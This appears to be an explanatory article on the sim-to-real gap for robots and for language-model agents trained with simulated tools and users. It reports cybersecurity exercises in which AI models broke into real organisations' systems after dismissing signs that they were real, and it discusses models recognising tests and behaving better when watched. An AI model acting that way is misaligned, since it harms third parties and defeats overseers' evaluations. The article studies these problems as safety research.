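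A single pass mark for simulators would be hard to justify, because the same simulator can be accurate for one purpose and useless for another. But without one, two authorities could look at the same 5 percent mismatch and reach different decisions. London mentions an industry group that is trying to develop standard measures of simulation quality, which would at least make such decisions easier to compare.

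### Treating transfer as safety evidence

Most researchers who study transfer test whether a policy still completes its task on the real system. Kim and colleagues argue for asking what each result proves about safety, and they list safety evidence across the sim-to-real gap as a separate research direction. They say a result about reliability or robustness counts as safety evidence only if researchers tie it to a specific hazard. For example, a robot arm might succeed equally often at putting cups on a shelf in simulation and in reality, but grip hard enough to crack some of them in both.

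A safety mechanism that works at one stage doesn't necessarily make the whole system safe. A guard that prevents collisions can't correct a misunderstood instruction, and a robot with a sound plan can still crush an object by gripping it too hard. Developers who move a policy to a different robot would need to check its safety again, because the new robot may have different strength and reach.

Evidence about a rare hazard has to combine real and simulated results. Suppose a developer wants to show that a delivery robot hits people less than once in 100,000 runs. The developer can't measure that rate directly before release, but can measure how often the robot passes within 30 centimetres of someone. If the simulator predicts that this happens in 2 percent of runs, 1,000 real runs should contain about 20 close passes, give or take nine. A count of 60 would show that the simulator is wrong.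 A count of 20 would support its prediction of close passes, but the developer would still rely on the simulator to estimate how many close passes lead to collisions. That estimate could be wrong if real people fail to notice the robot in ways that the simulated people never do.

Monitoring after release can test that last step. The UN rules require manufacturers to investigate safety-relevant events, report them to the authorities and use what they learn to revise their hazard analysis. A fleet also collects trials far faster than a test programme. A thousand robots making 100 runs a day each complete three million runs in a month, enough to support a claim that the failure rate is below one in a million if no run fails. If the developer replaces the policy every two weeks, each version completes only 1.4 million runs, which without failures supports a claim of less than about one in 470,000.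 To claim a lower rate, the developer has to show that evidence from the old version still applies to the new one.

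## Software agents trained with simulated tools and users

The gap between simulation and reality also affects software agents, which are language models that act through tools such as a web browser, a command line or a company's database. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is the policy. Its observation is the text so far, including the user's request, descriptions of the available tools and the results of earlier actions. Its action is either a message to the user or a tool call, which is a short piece of structured text that makes a program run.

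### Mock websites, sandboxes and simulated customers

An agent that learned to shop by trial and error on a real website would place thousands of unwanted orders. Developers therefore build mock websites with invented products, accounts and payments, and reset them after every attempt. For programming, they use a sandbox, an isolated computer where the agent can edit files and run code without affecting anything outside. For customer service, a second language model plays the customer and follows written instructions, such as to ask to exchange a pair of shoes but refuse a voucher.

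A program usually calculates the reward at the end of each attempt, for example by checking whether a shop's database contains the right order or whether the agent's code passes a set of tests. One common training algorithm, group relative policy optimization, has the model attempt the same task several times and compares each attempt's reward with the average. If two of eight attempts earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25. The algorithm then makes the actions in the two successful attempts more likely and the actions in the other six less likely.

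Programming suits this method because a sandbox can run the same software as the real machine, which leaves almost no dynamics gap. Mathematics suits it too, because the Lean language lets a program check every step of a proof, and a proof that is valid in training stays valid outside it. The reward can still be wrong, since code can pass every test without doing what the customer wanted.

Clients, colleagues and markets don't follow written rules. A client may forget to mention a deadline or change her mind after seeing a draft. The agent's own trades may move a market, and records of past prices can't show that effect.

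### Four gaps for software agents

In *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that many failures of software agents are familiar problems from robotics, and they sort these failures into four gaps.

The observation gap is a difference in what the agent reads. If its training requests were mostly in English and a user writes in Chinese, the agent may choose the right tool but copy a Chinese word into a field that accepts only English. The action gap is a difference in the available tools. Training tools are usually easy to tell apart, but a real system may contain two with the same name, one of them wrongly described. The transition gap is another name for the dynamics gap. A simulated tool always answers at once, while a real one may time out or return half of its data. The reward gap arises when training rewards only correct answers but the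 owner also pays for each call, so the agent may choose an expensive tool where a cheap one would do.

Their main evidence concerns language and comes from an earlier study of tool calls. The table gives the error rates.

| Model | English | Chinese | Hindi | Igbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0% | 49.5% | 40.0% | 18.0% |
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 28.5% | 25.5% | 20.0% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 14.0% | 47.5% | 37.5% | 31.0% |
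| Qwen3-Next-80B | 5.5% | 46.5% | 36.0% | 32.0% |
| Granite 4.0-H-Small | 4.0% | 40.5% | 24.5% | 19.0% |

All five models made fewer errors in Igbo than in Chinese, although they had almost certainly been trained on far more Chinese text. This suggests that, as Liu and colleagues say, the errors came mostly from filling in fields in the wrong language rather than from misunderstanding the request.

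In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), an overlapping team, measured all four gaps. They altered 199 short tool-use tasks in 22 ways, each based on a reported software fault or a published study, and tested 21 models. Typing errors and rephrased requests lowered accuracy by less than 5 percentage points, and confusing extra tools usually lowered it by 10 to 20. Accuracy fell by about 30 points when the first tool call returned an error, and by about 40 when the tools' names or descriptions gave a misleading impression of cost or speed. Larger models were not consistently more robust.

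The researchers made the first call fail every time, so these figures don't predict losses in real use. If a real service failed on one call in a hundred, a 30-point drop on those calls would lower the overall score by only 0.3 points. The tasks were also short, and nearly all the models were small, with at most 32 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest current agents.

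### Replacing simulated customers with people

Neither study tested agents on real people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) did in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, using τ-bench, a test in which an agent handles customer requests for an airline or a shop. They recruited 451 people to play the customer in 165 tasks, with three people attempting each task, then ran the same tasks with 31 language models as the customer. The main experiments used GPT-5.2 as the agent, and a repeat with Gemini-3.1-Pro produced much the same ranking of the simulators by similarity to people.

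GPT-5.2 succeeded in 63.6 percent of tasks when people played the customers and in up to 77.8 percent when the customers were simulated. The top figure is the highest of 31 results and is probably partly due to luck, but most of the general-purpose simulators produced a higher success rate than people did. The table compares the messages people wrote as customers with those GPT-4o wrote, and the differences may explain the higher rates.

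| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switching to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated customers also tended to give all their details at once. A real customer might write only that they need help with a return, so the agent has to ask for the rest.

The automatic reward was a poor predictor of people's judgments. People judged 70.6 percent of the conversations that failed the automatic check to be successes, and 33 percent of those that passed to be failures or only partial successes. If 64 of 100 conversations pass, the check's result differs from the customer's judgment in 47. Some of the disagreement may come from known errors in τ-bench's tasks and rewards, but an agent trained on such a check would often receive no reward for satisfying a customer.

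The participants were playing a role, so real customers with their own money at stake might differ even more from the simulators. The study used simulators only to test agents, not to train them. An agent trained with simulators could do worse with people, because training would favour whatever works on simulated customers who are patient and volunteer everything, just as robot policies learn to exploit errors in physics simulators.

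Simulated customers can make an agent look better or worse than it is. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on τ-bench's retail tasks. The simulators overestimated the agent's success on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones. The success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on the simulator. The simulators were least reliable as substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, so a company that relied on them might not notice that its agent serves these customers badly.

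### Whether the gap explains where AI has had most effect

Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, argues that gaps like these explain why AI has changed programming and mathematics much more than law, architecture or sales. In simulation, he notes, robots learn to walk more easily than they learn to hammer, because a floor stays the same whatever the robot does but a hammer shifts in the hand. He says programming and mathematics resemble walking because a training environment can reproduce them almost exactly. Nearly every other white-collar profession involves other people and the wider world, which he considers almost impossible to simulate. He therefore doubts that AI will cause the massive disruption many people expect in those professions in 2027 or 2028.

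The experiments with people support part of this argument by showing that current simulated customers are inaccurate. But programming and mathematics are also easy to score automatically, so we can't tell from their rapid progress how much accurate simulation contributed.

Training also seems to need less accuracy than Lee's argument requires. Kumar, Fu and colleagues' four-legged robot crossed a mattress after training only on rigid ground, and a software agent can likewise correct itself by asking a client what she meant. GPT-5.2 completed almost two-thirds of its tasks with real people, 14 points below its rate with the easiest simulator. But the study doesn't report how GPT-5.2 learned to deal with customers, and changing a flight is much simpler than advising a client in a lawsuit, where a mistake may go unnoticed for years.

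Programming may be the strongest counterexample. Programmers also have clients who don't know what they want, and no sandbox reproduces those clients. Coding agents have still transformed the profession, as Lee says, because they can do the part of the work that a sandbox reproduces while people handle the rest. Lawyers and architects might divide their work the same way, though Lee could reply that less of it can be checked automatically.

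Some of the delay has other causes. *Anthropic's New AI Report Accidentally Reveals an Industry-Sized Weak Spot* (Romero, 2026) discusses a comparison in which language models could in theory speed up 94 percent of tasks in computing and mathematics, but people used Anthropic's models for only 33 percent. In law, the figures were about 90 and 20 percent. Use therefore lags well behind what is theoretically possible even in computing and mathematics, where simulation is easy, though the lag is larger in law.

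In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan emphasises factors other than capability that affect whether an organisation can use an agent. In Persuasion's *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Luis Garicano points to bottlenecks such as clinical trials, since AI could propose many new cancer drugs but each would still need years of testing. He adds that the number of programmers has not fallen much. Lee's theory can't explain that, because Lee uses programming as an example of a small gap. The theory is more convincing as an explanation of why agents' skills are uneven than of why jobs have changed slowly.

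### Treating a real system as an exercise

For some software agents, the right action depends on whether the environment is simulated. For example, breaking into a computer is acceptable in a security exercise but a crime outside it. A walking robot's policy doesn't need to distinguish simulation from reality, because the right way to walk is the same in both.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which a model has to find a piece of secret information on another machine in an invented network. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that ran the exercises. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment and entered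 Hugging Face's systems. It found six runs, in three separate incidents, in which its models had broken into the systems of three real organizations.

The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

| Model | What it took its surroundings to be | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Part of the exercise at first. In all four runs, its written reasoning later recognised that the system was real, though in two it decided that the real company must be part of the exercise | Continued |
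| Claude Mythos 5 | Possibly the real internet, then a simulation again | Continued, and software it had released ran on 15 real systems |
| An internal research model | A simulation for most of the run, then a real system with no connection to the exercise | Stopped |

Mythos 5 wrote at first that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then dismissed this concern, partly because the computers showed a date in 2026, which it treated as proof that the setting was staged. When automated scanners began running its software, it assumed they were part of the exercise.

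Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. The models were doing their assigned task, and Anthropic says their belief was arguably reasonable. It also says the lengths Mythos 5 went to fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever the model believed. The newest model behaved best, but Anthropic warns against drawing conclusions from three incidents that were not a controlled comparison. The account is Anthropic's description of its own mistake, although the company was arranging a review by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI.

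A mistaken belief that a target is part of an exercise doesn't fully excuse an agent for breaking into it. Suppose that breaking in is worth 1 unit if the target is part of the exercise and does 1,000 units of harm if it is real. The agent should then stop once it thinks there is more than about one chance in a thousand that the target is real, long before it is convinced. An agent trained only in simulations has no reason to learn this caution, because none of its targets was real and stopping to check could only have lowered its reward.

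### Recognising a test

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use, which would mislead the people running the test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 percent of real tasks but never in a test it recognises, and it recognises 80 percent of tests. Its measured rate will be 0.2 percent, a fifth of the real one. A model may also behave worse in a test because it concludes that its actions there have no consequences.

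In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, and asked each model to classify each record. They scored each model by the chance that it rates a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. Within each of the three companies' model families, the newest model scored highest.

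This is hard to measure because a record can look real or artificial for irrelevant reasons. Every model tended to rate conversations written by Claude models as more like real use, and the writer's identity accounted for 11 percent of the variation in the ratings. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues partly corrected for this. They also asked the models directly how real the records looked, so the scores show what a model can detect when asked, not whether it considers whether it is being tested while working.

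Developers check the models' written reasoning for unprompted suspicion of being tested. *Eval-suspicion (without full eval-awareness) probably still changes model behavior a lot*, a forum post, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 mentions being tested in about 21 percent of tests but, when shown a test beside a record of real use, identifies the test 79 percent of the time. The post argues that even slight suspicion may change behaviour, so the lower figure could be falsely reassuring. Anthropic reports "concerning hints" of the problem in Opus 4.8, with only modest effects on behaviour.

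The most recent measurement, in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), compares how often a model called Beam mentions being tested during safety tests with how often it does so in ordinary use. The rates were similar except in a test of attempts to get around its restrictions. The report warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) supports this concern, finding that in all six models it examined, a simple classifier could tell tests from real use by reading the network's internal activity.

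Evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites experiments in which models took fewer covert actions when their reasoning mentioned a test, and removing such reasoning could increase those actions. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a finding that mentioning a test has limited effect on behaviour. It also cites a 2025 study in which only five of 25 models showed a difference of more than 1 percent in how often they complied with requests. A difference that small could still matter if the harm is rare and serious.

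In 2025, Anthropic chose not to report full results from a set of extreme scenarios because Claude Haiku 4.5 often recognised them as tests (Willison, 2025). *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes an outside evaluator that declined to judge whether a leading model was safe because the model so often mentioned being tested.

More realistic tests would be harder for models to recognise, but they could make incidents like Anthropic's more likely. Cybersecurity exercises often contain realistic details, so a realistic target gave the models little reason to think they had left the exercise. Developers need tests that models can't recognise and models that stop when they might be dealing with something real. A model that acted with the same care in tests and in real use would meet both needs, but a test can't confirm this behaviour if the model can recognise the test.

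### Which remedies from robotics carry over

Varied training helps agents that use tools. *AgentRobustBench* retrained a small model on tasks with altered requests, tools and descriptions, much as robotics engineers vary friction and mass. The model's average accuracy on altered tasks rose from 40.4 to 46.3 percent, while its accuracy on ordinary tasks stayed at about 64 percent. Training included no failed tool calls, yet the accuracy lost to such failures fell from 31.5 to 23.1 points. The retrained model was more persistent, giving up after an error about 240 times instead of 380, although it more often tried again with the wrong call.

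Simulated users are harder to vary than simulated tools, because nobody has a list of the properties that matter. Zhou, Sun and colleagues tried instructing a simulator to behave more like their participants. On 50 tasks, some of the simulator's habits became more human, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100, and it predicted the agent's success less accurately. Combining simulators may work better. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compared 24 simulators with real users in coding and writing, and took a first step toward closing the gap by pairing simulators whose behaviours complement each other.

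Variation doesn't prevent a model from recognising tests if all the variants share a clue. For example, adding more mock companies doesn't make the tests more convincing if every company has an obviously invented name.

Correcting a simulator with real data also works better for tools than for users. A company can record how often its services fail and make its mock services fail as often. Liu and colleagues propose learning a function that turns clean simulated results into realistic ones, but they have not tested this. Recorded conversations are less useful because they show only how customers replied to the agent they were talking to. Four models that other researchers had trained to imitate users or write like people scored between 46.9 and 67.2 on the similarity scale, below the best general-purpose model at 76.0. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend collecting one set of human conversations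 to improve a simulator and a separate set to test it.

Developers can also build tests from real conversations by having the new model rewrite only the last few messages. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues found that this left traces of the original writer even when they replaced nine messages, so it doesn't make a test look fully natural to the model.

Staged release is easier for software in some ways. An agent can begin by drafting replies that a person approves, and a company can restore a database from a backup, whereas an injury to a pedestrian can't be undone. Developers can first use simulated users to compare many agents, then have people check a smaller sample of tasks, as Zhou, Sun and colleagues suggest. But a sent email can't be recalled, and thousands of copies of an agent can make the same mistake at once. A model might also recognise that it is being closely watched in the first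 stage and behave better then than it does later, which wouldn't be expected of a robot's walking policy. Developers therefore have to keep monitoring agents after the early stages.

The first stage also needs reliable containment. A robot can practise behind a fence, but a software agent with an unnoticed internet connection can reach strangers anywhere in the world. Anthropic says checking every connection before the exercises and watching the logs as they ran would have helped reveal the mistake. It also thinks its models probably would not have gone online if the instructions had stated which systems were off limits. The safeguards on its released models would have blocked the attacks, but Anthropic had switched them off to measure what the models could do.

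A guard for a software agent can be simpler than one for a robot. For example, a program can block every connection outside an approved list without having to predict how anything will move. But an approved list is no help in detecting an email that misleads a client or a contract that leaves out something important. Catching those harms would require understanding the situation almost as well as the agent does.
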